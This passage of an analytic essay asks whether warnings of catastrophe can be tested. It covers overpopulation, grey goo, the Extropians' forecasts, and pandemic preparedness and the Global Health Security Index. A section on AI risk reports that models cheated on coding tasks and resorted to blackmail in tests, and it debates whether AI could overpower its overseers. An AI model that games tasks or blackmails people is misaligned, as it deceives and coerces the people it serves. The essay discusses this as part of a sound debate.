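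Fears of overpopulation also did harm. The Paddocks wanted to deny food aid to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to sterilise men with three or more children. During India's state of emergency, the government sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under threat of losing pay, housing or other benefits, and an official inquiry counted more than 1,700 deaths. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, partly because of projections by a missile scientist, Song Jian, who had learned of Western ideas about limits to growth on a trip to Europe. Both governments had their own reasons for wanting smaller families, and India had run a family planning programme since 1952, so Western writers were at most one cause among several. Still, the harm from a false alarm includes what governments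 do because they believe it.

### Grey goo and the Extropians

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped, they might consume every living thing, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a wide audience in 2000.

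No experiment has refuted Drexler's warning about self-copying machines, and it included no date by which the disaster should have happened. It lost support because people thought harder about how the machines would work. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need machines that roam freely and copy themselves, and that such machines would be hard to design and of little use for manufacturing. They concluded that an accident was very unlikely, but didn't rule out that someone might build such a machine on purpose. This is a respectable way for a warning to lose support, but it depended on Drexler being willing to revise his own warning.

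Drexler did give dates for the technology. In 1995 he and six others made forecasts as members of the Extropians, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) reviewed their estimates for developments including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would eat asteroids. Drexler did worst. He expected complete molecular assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death, and human minds running on computers to arrive by 2026, but none of them has.

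A forecast is no longer a dated forecast if a missed date can be excused by saying that only the timing was wrong. Anyone can say this about any missed date, so it is a weak defence of him, even if everything he predicted arrives by the 2050s and he turns out to have been off by a factor of only two. It is fairer to credit him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would exist within a decade. Hardly anyone else expected this, and the World Wide Web arrived on time.

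### Counting the failures

The Extropians included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who later did much to spread concern about AI. Tabarrok was surprised by how much of the modern debate the group had already covered in 1996. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist Dylan Matthews regrets having dismissed such people in 2015, but still cites the Extropians' record as a case of speculation "going badly wrong". How good the group's record looks depends on which of its forecasts one picks.

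Lists of vindicated warnings have the same problem, known as a selection effect. Someone who collects ten warnings that came true learns what successful warnings look like, but not how often warnings succeed. Those ten would represent a 50% success rate if there were 20 comparable warnings, but only 1% if there were 1,000. Critics can be just as selective. A list of only Ehrlich, Y2K and the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu pandemic that never came would make every warning look foolish.

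A fair count requires choosing the warnings by a rule before checking how they turned out. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky examined the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people commonly call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because he knew they had done well or badly. He thought the comparison was in many ways unfair to today's forecasts about AI, which involve more work. The software engineer Dan Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all those he could evaluate had poor records. He also discussed some people with good records, but admitted that this part of the comparison was biased because he had chosen them himself.

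Starting from a complete list is better still. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technological innovations they thought likely by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later had eight experts independently rate all 100 on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" They judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. This is a fair test of Kahn and Wiener, though the items are mostly inventions, not disasters.

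Warnings are hard to count because many have no clear outcome. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases for the European Environment Agency that critics had called false alarms, and concluded that only four really were, including the swine flu campaign. But they excluded cases in which the evidence was still unsettled and alarms that had never led to regulation, so a broader definition would have yielded more. A tally would therefore need at least four categories, for warnings that came true, warnings that proved false, warnings that people acted on before anyone could tell whether they were right, and warnings that are still unresolved.

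### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

The best-known recent version of the charge is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with alien goals and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuit of those goals. The critics run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work.

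Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of hostile superintelligence that also makes predictions about weaker systems, which people can check. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is poor evidence, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that any behaviour can be made to fit a hidden motive, and they compare the reply to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

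The analogy leaves out the training. If a colleague's job depended on bringing cookies, the cookies would be weaker evidence of generosity. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite cases of bad behaviour, such as models that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests, as what their theory predicts. They can't count those cases and ignore the ones where models behaved well. Suppose their theory gives a 20% chance of bad behaviour in some test and a rival theory gives 5%. Bad behaviour would multiply the odds in favour of their theory by four, and good behaviour would multiply them by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. As with pandemics, a quiet result is weak evidence against the warning, but many independent quiet results would add up.

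Barnett and colleagues also think the bad behaviour looks human rather than alien, since people cheat and blackmail too. This objection matters less than it sounds, because a superintelligent system with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous enough, as a reader pointed out when their essay appeared on the EA Forum. Another reader replied that this would no longer be the book's argument.

Much of the disagreement is about whether weak AI systems show how strong ones will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers must get alignment right before an AI can overpower them, and can't test beforehand whether they have. Their critics see no sharp divide between systems that can overpower people and systems that can't. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and say AI systems will pass through a similar stage in which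 people can find and correct faults. If so, the theory will be tested before it is too late. A forum commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it in weaker ones, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. The commenter also thought it silly to answer a logical argument about the future by saying that there is no empirical evidence yet.

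That last reply is right that people can reason soundly about things that have never happened, as the physicists did about igniting the atmosphere. But those physicists had measured laws and could calculate a margin of safety. An argument from evolution to AI training has nothing comparable, and it supports a moderate probability much better than the near-certainty in the book's title. The critics' demand for evidence is a good reason to doubt that near-certainty, but not to think the danger is negligible.

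### Making a warning testable

People who give a warning can state early on what they expect to see before the harm occurs. Gartner did this for Y2K with its 35% figure, perhaps unintentionally. Someone worried about mirror bacteria could predict how immune cells will respond to the mirror-image proteins that chemists can already make, and give a date by which the experiment should be done. The prediction has to be one that sceptics would not also make, because otherwise its success would not support the warning.

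They can also say what would make them stop. Y2K had a deadline, and the Senate committee disbanded within weeks of it. Most speculative risks have no deadline, so a programme needs a condition for stopping. The $1 billion programme in the earlier example would break even only if the probability of the danger was at least one in six. If the people running it had published that figure at the start, they would have found it harder to carry on once the evidence put the probability below it.

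Scored forecasts would show whose judgement to trust. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that old forecasts are often too vague to score. Even precise forecasts of rare disasters are hard to compare, because a forecaster who says 2% and one who says 0.5% will get almost the same score in any year without a disaster. Tournament organisers therefore ask the same people many related questions that will have answers sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a large tournament on existential risk overestimated how far climate technology would develop by 2024. More answers are due in 2030. A good score on solar power or computer spending is better evidence of good judgement about extinction than a reputation is, though it is still only indirect.

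Bets can work too, if the terms are adjusted. Someone who expects AI to bring either extinction or limitless wealth has no use for winnings afterwards. Two readers of the Mechanize essay discussed a bet that would avoid this problem. The sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately, and if the world was still recognisable at the end of 2034, the other reader would repay twice that sum plus whatever global shares had gained. The sceptic allowed for a 25% chance that more ordinary problems would prevent repayment. The other reader was too busy to settle the terms.

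Natural comparisons are the most direct answer to the preparedness paradox, because they show what happened to people who didn't prepare. They are most convincing when someone chooses the comparison beforehand, as the Senate committee in effect did by naming Italy. Governments could prepare for such comparisons by recording what each country or region has done and what they expect to happen there, then funding an evaluation whatever the result. Quiggin would also give someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the devil's advocate once argued against candidates for sainthood. No such comparison is possible for a disaster that would strike everyone at once, so warnings about it can only be tested before it happens.

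## What did advocates of pandemic preparedness predict and obtain before 2020?

Between 1992 and 2019, scientists, officials and donors repeatedly warned that a severe pandemic was coming and that governments were not ready. People can check these warnings because a severe pandemic did come. Most gave no date, so this was not a bold prediction. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a 2% chance in any year, the chance of at least one in those 28 years was 43%. A harder test is whether the advocates got the details right and whether anyone acted on their warnings.

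### Lederberg's committee

Joshua Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize for research on how bacteria exchange genes, was one of the best-known early advocates. He co-chaired the committee that wrote *Emerging Infections* (1992) for the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health. The committee was confident that new diseases would appear, because people were travelling more and moving into new habitats while microbes continued to evolve, but thought it "impossible to predict their individual emergence in time and place".

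Most of its recommendations were for general-purpose capacity. It called for a worldwide network to detect clusters of unusual illness, laboratories to identify the cause, and more trained epidemiologists. It also recommended stockpiles of some vaccines and a "surge" capacity to develop and make new ones quickly. The government could either promise manufacturers to buy their vaccines or build its own factories.

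The committee pointed out that the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed 90,000 Americans and cost $26.8 billion in 1992 prices, almost three times the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health. It did not know whether the better surveillance it proposed would have limited the spread of HIV, and it accepted that no budget could guarantee protection from a new microbe.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded with a national strategy for emerging infections. Vaccine production received large sums only in 2005, after a frightening strain of influenza appeared.

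Lederberg also worried that people might spread disease on purpose. He said in Relias Media's *Emerging infections threaten 21st century global village* that secret research on deadlier microbes was "really the black cloud hovering over us".

### Smallpox and bird flu

Fear of a deliberate attack brought in money sooner. In 1998 a group at Johns Hopkins University began to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. In June 2001 the group, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. The center's *2018 Annual Report* describes Dark Winter as "highly influential" in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine.

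This is the organiser's own account, and other events make it hard to confirm. The CDC had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in September 2000. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, came a few months after the exercise. The government then decided to buy enough vaccine for every American. Dark Winter may have drawn officials' attention to smallpox specifically, but they would probably have bought more vaccine without it.

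By 2005 the main worry was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about half the people known to have caught it. That November President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6.1 billion, mostly for vaccines, antiviral drugs and faster ways to make vaccine. In 2006 Congress created an agency to develop medical countermeasures and a senior post in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to lead preparation for health emergencies.

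Bush's warning was much more specific than Lederberg's and attracted far more money, but it was partly wrong. The next pandemic, in 2009, came from a different influenza strain, H1N1, and was much milder than planners had feared. This is the nearsightedness that Ord described. Influenza drugs don't work against a coronavirus, whereas a permanent office for health emergencies can respond to either.

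### Three warnings after Ebola

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa led to another round of spending. Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money, some of which went to the HHS office that later ran the Crimson Contagion exercise, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*.

In 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a talk that millions of people watched in 2020. He said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. Ebola patients are usually too ill to travel by the time they are infectious, he said, but the next virus might spread through people who felt well enough to board a plane. He called for a reserve of medical workers, regular "germ games" to practise a response, and more research on vaccines and tests. In 2017 his foundation,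 the Wellcome Trust and several governments started a coalition to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, with $460 million. The experience of Ebola probably influenced that decision more than his talk did.

In 2018, the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of research priorities, meaning a serious epidemic caused by a microbe not yet known to infect people. As a forecast, it ruled out almost nothing, but it was a reason to invest in methods that would work against many microbes. The list also included SARS and MERS, two deadly diseases caused by coronaviruses. Those entries were the better forecast, because the virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related to the one that causes SARS.

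The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up after Ebola, published its first annual report in September 2019. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The board gave governments and international bodies until September 2020 to make progress on a list of actions. The outbreak in Wuhan began about three months after the report appeared, so the report could have had little effect on preparedness.

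### Exercise Cygnus and Exercise Alice

Governments and universities also tested their plans against imaginary outbreaks. The four best-known exercises of the years before COVID-19 used very different diseases.

| Exercise | Date | Imagined disease | Imagined toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus (Britain) | October 2016 | Influenza | 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths in Britain |
| Clade X (United States) | May 2018 | Engineered parainfluenza virus | 150 million deaths worldwide within a year |
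| Crimson Contagion (United States) | August 2019 | H7N9 bird flu | 110 million Americans ill |
| Event 201 (international) | October 2019 | New coronavirus | 65 million deaths worldwide in 18 months |

More than 950 people took part in Cygnus, a three-day exercise that began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not expand fast enough, and organisations had planned separately. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed much more support to take them.

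The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes what happened next. Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, apparently without mentioning that central conclusion, and a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board started work in March. Its plan covered social care, staff absences, how to handle large numbers of deaths, and a draft emergency law that became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But the plan left out three ideas from the February meeting: considering keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic, and looking at more radical ways of controlling transmission.

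Progress then slowed. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but that April ministers set out another year of work. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, although Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that its existence had reassured him. The ministerial committee above the board did not meet after February 2017.

Eight months before Cygnus, officials held a smaller exercise that was closer to what happened in 2020. In Exercise Alice, an imagined outbreak of MERS in England grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had dealt with MERS in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health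 department never assigned these actions to anyone. Officials completed some in part, but did not write the paper on South Korea or plan for quarantine. England's local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, defended the approach at the inquiry. She said that no government could plan for everything, that Britain relied on adapting general capabilities to whatever happened, and that her staff lacked the capacity to study many pandemic scenarios. This is a reasonable defence of general-purpose capacity, but Britain had little of the capacity it needed for COVID-19. It had no system of testing and contact tracing that could expand to the whole population, and England's specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds between them.

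### The American exercises

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X, a pandemic exercise, in Washington in May 2018, with prominent people from politics and public health playing the country's leaders. In the scenario, a fringe group that wanted to reduce the human population had released a parainfluenza virus containing genetic material from Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats. The Center's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) lists the organisers' six policy goals, including the ability to develop vaccines and drugs for a new microbe "within months not years", a stronger public health system, and a national plan for using every hospital in a catastrophe.

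In the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018), members of the team judged that the world could detect and contain an outbreak early in theory, but probably not in practice. According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*, the centre later ran an adapted version of the exercise for a policy commission in Washington, and members of Congress took part. This spread the message among influential people, although it is hard to link any particular policy to it.

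Crimson Contagion was much larger. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, and it imagined a bird flu that began in China and reached the United States with travellers. HuffPost reported that the scenario had 110 million Americans expected to fall ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes problems that Americans would read about constantly a few months later:

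- **Authority.** HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to give other departments tasks.
- **Money.** HHS would need more than $10 billion at once. It probably could not use the federal disaster fund, because the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster.
- **Supplies.** American factories could not make enough vaccines, drugs, syringes or N95 masks, a type that filters fine particles. Importing them would not fill the gap, because other countries would be trying to buy them too.
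- **Communication.** States did not know how to ask for supplies or why federal officials refused some requests, and the states that closed schools did so at different times.

Robert Kadlec, the official in charge, signed the report's covering letter on 9 December 2019. Three weeks later the CDC learned of the outbreak in China. HHS officials told congressional auditors that they had been too busy with COVID-19 to deal with the findings. Nobody could have built a mask industry between August and December, so this failure alone is weak evidence of how seriously officials took the exercise.

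GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) covers 74 federal exercises on biological threats from 2009 to 2019. In a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, GAO found the same weaknesses in coordination and information across the decade. Agencies rarely practised for supply problems, which made those problems much harder to learn about. Of 28 exercises with usable information, none was designed to test supply chain security, and only four single exercises and one series tested logistics. In 2019 only 25 states listed a pandemic among the threats they were most vulnerable to.

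Agencies had acted on some lessons. In 2017 they revised the main federal plan for biological emergencies to account for H1N1, Ebola and Zika. In 2018 they updated a more detailed plan for pandemic viruses, which officials adapted for COVID-19 in March 2020. The auditors found many revised documents, but federal and state officials still felt underprepared.

The Center for Health Security ran Event 201, a pandemic simulation, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation in New York on 18 October 2019. In the scenario, a coronavirus passed from bats to pigs and then to people in Brazil, and people with mild symptoms spread it. The World Economic Forum's *Live Simulation Exercise to Prepare Public and Private Leaders for Pandemic Response* (2019) advertised the event with an estimate that pandemics could cost an average of 0.7% of world output a year, roughly $600 billion at the time.

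The three organisers issued seven recommendations on 17 January 2020, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020). By then the virus was already spreading in China, so governments had no time to carry them out. The Center's full text, *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020), recommends larger international stockpiles, more capacity to make vaccines and tests, financial support for essential businesses and better ways to counter false information. It also urges governments to keep travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic.

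### What donors paid

Philanthropists spent much less than governments but were freer to fund neglected work. Open Philanthropy started working on biosecurity in 2015. An informal estimate that circulated among effective altruists put its biosecurity spending before the pandemic at about $65 million. About $20 million of that went to the Center for Health Security in September 2019, a month before Event 201. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives a total of more than $200 million across over 120 grants. That total includes grants made after COVID-19 began, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the $65 million estimate.

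If the estimate is about right, Open Philanthropy's spending over roughly five years was a little over 1% of what Congress provided for Ebola in one emergency. The money could support experts and helped pay for exercises such as Clade X and Event 201, but it could not have bought a national mask stockpile or paid for the $10 billion response that HHS officials thought they would need.

Other effective altruists often discussed pandemics but gave little money to work on them. The movement's career advisers treated pandemics as a high priority. But according to a count in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on distant and catastrophic risks, had made only five grants on pandemics, worth $114,000 in total. It had given about 19 times as much to work on AI. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, also gave little to pandemic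 work. Among the 100 organisations to which they reported giving most, only two specialised in biosecurity. These two had received $507,000, including donations made after the pandemic began, which was less than half a percent of the total for all 100.

Small donors may have had a good reason to hold back, because another thousand dollars could have added little if Open Philanthropy was already funding the best projects. People who changed careers also contributed in ways that don't appear in lists of donations. Even so, the movement as a whole deserves little credit for funding pandemic preparedness before 2020, because nearly all the money came from one grant-maker.

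### Scoring the predictions

Many documents published before COVID-19 warned of new outbreaks and poor preparation. De Araujo and de Vasconcelos Costa survey them and argue that the pandemic was not unpredictable. But a collection of such warnings is subject to the selection effect described earlier. The table therefore scores the advocates and exercises described above on the same set of subjects, including those on which they did badly.

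| Subject | Expectation before 2020 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of disease | A respiratory virus, usually influenza | A respiratory coronavirus | Half right |
| Silent spread | People who felt fairly well might spread it | They did | Right |
| Supplies | Too few masks, drugs and tests | Severe shortages in early 2020 | Right |
| Coordination | Confusion over who was in charge | Leadership of the American response changed hands in March 2020 | Right |
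| Vaccines | None in the first year, in Event 201 | Mass vaccination began in December 2020 | Too pessimistic |
| Borders | Governments might close them but should not | Most governments closed them | Foreseen only as a mistake |
| Rich countries | Better prepared than poor ones | The United States and Britain had high death rates | Wrong |
| Public masks and clean air | Little attention to either | Both became major disputes | Missing |

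The predictions about supplies and coordination deserve the most credit because they were specific, several groups made them independently, and governments could have acted on them. The US Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2022) noted in a majority report that experts had also warned for decades that officials would fail to adapt old plans to new threats.

Event 201's coronavirus deserves less credit than people often give it. The organisers said in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the exercise was not a forecast and that their imaginary virus differed from the real one. Their earlier exercises had used smallpox and an engineered parainfluenza virus, and if they kept choosing plausible diseases, one was likely to match a real outbreak eventually. The scenario's 65 million deaths were also far too many for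 COVID-19. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, in 2020 and 2021. A line from the scenario, quoted in Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*, was too pessimistic in ruling out any vaccine in the first year.

British and American preparedness exercises covered more than influenza, although critics often say that planners thought only about that disease. Of the 13 main British exercises between 2003 and 2018, six concerned influenza and five concerned SARS or MERS. Of the 71 American exercises with a known scenario, 24 involved deliberate attacks, 22 involved natural influenza, 13 involved other natural diseases that mainly affect people, and 12 concerned animals or plants. The criticism is true of Britain's main pandemic plan, which dated from 2011. Officials "virtually abandoned" it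 when COVID-19 arrived, according to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024) says the inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

British officials had considered a coronavirus outbreak several times, but always assumed they could contain it. Their large scenarios all involved influenza, and they assumed that an influenza pandemic would infect much of the population whatever they did. As a result, none of the exercises in any part of Britain covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that leaving it out of the national risk assessments was a fundamental error.

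Advocates also had too much confidence in rich countries. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second. Advocates had often described pandemics as starting in countries with weak health systems and then spreading to everyone else. They said less about the possibility that a rich government with good laboratories and detailed plans might still respond badly.

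Advice on masks and borders was also thin. The Event 201 recommendations mention protective equipment only for transport workers, and Crimson Contagion treated N95 masks mainly as a supply problem. Neither exercise prepared governments to decide whether everyone should wear a mask, or how to make indoor air safer if the virus was airborne. The Event 201 organisers correctly expected frightened politicians to restrict travel, but they discussed this almost entirely as an economic harm to avoid. Taiwan had learned from SARS to combine early travel restrictions with rapid testing and quarantine, and in 2020 that combination kept its outbreak small.

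## Did the preparation help when COVID-19 came?

Taiwan had fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than past trends would have predicted, according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. The United States, which the Global Health Security Index had ranked first in the world for preparedness, had far more than predicted. A few countries can't show whether preparation helped, though people often use such contrasts to argue that it was useless. Comparisons of nearly all countries, the history of the vaccines, and the advice that preparedness experts gave in early 2020 provide better evidence.

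### Did countries with high scores lose fewer people?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the research arm of *The Economist*. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then gave each country a score out of 100. The questions fell into six categories: prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes how well a government works and how unequal a society is. The 2019 index concluded that no country was sufficiently prepared, so first place did not mean that a country was ready. One critic complained that Britain could get credit for having a plan and holding exercises, although the plan was poor and officials had not updated it after the exercises.

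The index did poorly in the first comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. Six months into the pandemic, Think Global Health, a site published by the Council on Foreign Relations, plotted countries' index scores against the deaths they reported in the fifty days after their first death. Countries with higher scores had higher death rates, even after an adjustment for age. Vietnam ranked only 50th but was among the most successful at containing the virus.

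These results depended partly on when deaths were counted. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the major EU countries and Britain over time. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of +0.52 (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). By the end of 2020 the relationship had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed, to −0.55.

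The comparison between countries also depends on how well each one counted its deaths. A post-mortem study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures. A country that tests widely and certifies deaths carefully can therefore look worse than one that does neither. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this in steps, using deaths in the first 300 days and holding income constant. With reported deaths, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 3% higher. After correcting for missing deaths, the associated death rate was 7% lower, and after also correcting for age, it was 10% lower. Only the last of these results was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely.

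Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made a similar comparison for 183 countries. They used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which don't depend on anyone diagnosing COVID-19. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people it would have lost if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate:

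comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all ages of (American death rate × number of people)

Suppose two countries, one with a younger population than the other, each have 20,000 excess deaths. At American rates, the younger country would have had 10,000 and the older one 40,000. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are 2 and 0.5, so the older country did much better than its death toll suggests.

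Before the age adjustment, countries with higher scores did slightly worse (a correlation of +0.11). After it, they did better (−0.39). With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. The United States was the main exception, with the highest score but only 41st place among 57 rich countries. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that its response suffered because states followed different strategies, early rules delayed testing, and officials gave mixed messages.

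### How strong is that result?

The result is weaker evidence for preparedness than NTI claimed in *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality*, where one of the group's vice presidents called it "clear evidence of the immense value" of preparedness. The excess deaths were estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. For nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, they came from a statistical model because reliable death records did not exist.

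When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, the link disappeared. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the WHO and *Economist* models rely too much on official counts. They may be right, but their main result then depends on the countries with the least data. NTI's release does not mention that the link disappeared with the other estimates.

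The study also tested 57 measures, and some of them would probably have looked important by chance. The researchers therefore required a p-value below 0.0009 (the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed). With income held constant, the overall score narrowly missed that threshold, at 0.0015. Nearly all the measures that met it were in the risk environment category, including government effectiveness and socioeconomic resilience. That category was also the only one whose link held when the researchers used the other two sets of death estimates. The study's firmest result is therefore that well-governed countries lost fewer people. The evidence is much weaker on whether laboratories, stockpiles and emergency plans saved lives.

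Several of the authors had an interest in the result. Three of the eight worked at NTI and two at the Gates Foundation, a major funder of preparedness work. The senior author, Jennifer Nuzzo, had co-written the index's reports. The authors declared no competing interests. They reported the failed check, including in the paper's abstract, but a favourable result from an index's own makers especially needs independent confirmation.

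### Islands and wealth

Other researchers provided some independent support by analysing 49 island jurisdictions separately from 145 others. Among the non-islands, the correlation between index score and age-adjusted excess mortality was −0.53, and each additional five points was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Among the islands, the correlation was only −0.17, which could easily be chance. Islands scored slightly lower on average, 35 against 39, but their excess mortality was 59 per 100,000, against 155 elsewhere. Seven jurisdictions had fewer deaths than expected over the two years, and all but Mongolia were islands. Islands can close their borders more easily, and a country that keeps the virus out has less need for the other things the index measures.

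The index gave higher scores to countries that had not recently restricted trade or travel because of disease. This scoring reflected much the same objection to closed borders that the organisers of Event 201 expressed. Among non-island countries, those that scored higher on this measure had more excess deaths.

This analysis used a newer set of estimates from the research programme that IHME leads, so it doesn't escape the problem of missing death records. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records and index scores. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. Advanced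 economies averaged 58 on the index, compared with 47 for emerging ones, and had fewer excess deaths, which could have many causes besides preparedness. This suggests that the scores partly measured wealth and competent government, though it doesn't prove that they were irrelevant, because dividing a small sample makes a real link harder to detect.

Comparing countries at one moment can't show what would have happened if a particular country had prepared more. *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design, comparing changes over time in two groups of countries. It studied childhood vaccination, a service that health systems have to keep running in an emergency. Between 2015–2019 and 2020–2022, average coverage fell by 0.4 percentage points in the 22 countries scoring 57 or more, and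 by 3.3 points in the other 169. Adjusting for income and region reduced the difference between the groups from 2.9 points to 0.9.

That is modest evidence that high-scoring countries coped better. The researchers chose the cut-off of 57 by trying each score in turn until a protective effect appeared, which makes a positive result more likely. And a country can keep up its measles vaccinations while failing to stop a new virus.

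### Did trust matter more?

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found that none of 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful link with either the number of infections or the share of infected people who died. They studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for age, income, population density and other conditions. They used IHME's estimates, as Ledesma and colleagues did, so their less favourable conclusion must come partly from differences in what each group measured and adjusted for.

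Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other, and where there was less corruption. If these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by about 40%. But as with preparedness, the link may not be causal. Danes may trust one another because their institutions work, and those institutions may have limited infections. Most of the variation in infection rates also remained unexplained.

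Other findings on trust are mixed. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* finds lower mortality where social trust was higher. But *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* describes a study of 127 countries in which those with more trust in government and science had fewer deaths, while those with more trust in society had more deaths. People who trusted their neighbours may have wrongly assumed those neighbours would stay home when ill.

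The index's own team had already found that social conditions mattered. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues used *The Economist*'s death estimates for between 112 and 128 countries. By the 500th day of a country's outbreak, each additional point towards "very clean" on a 100-point corruption scale was associated with 3.7 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. Countries that had seen cases of SARS or MERS did better for the first 300 days. Countries that scored higher for practising their response plans had slightly more deaths. These correlations don't show that practising plans caused deaths, or that the measures associated with fewer deaths prevented them.

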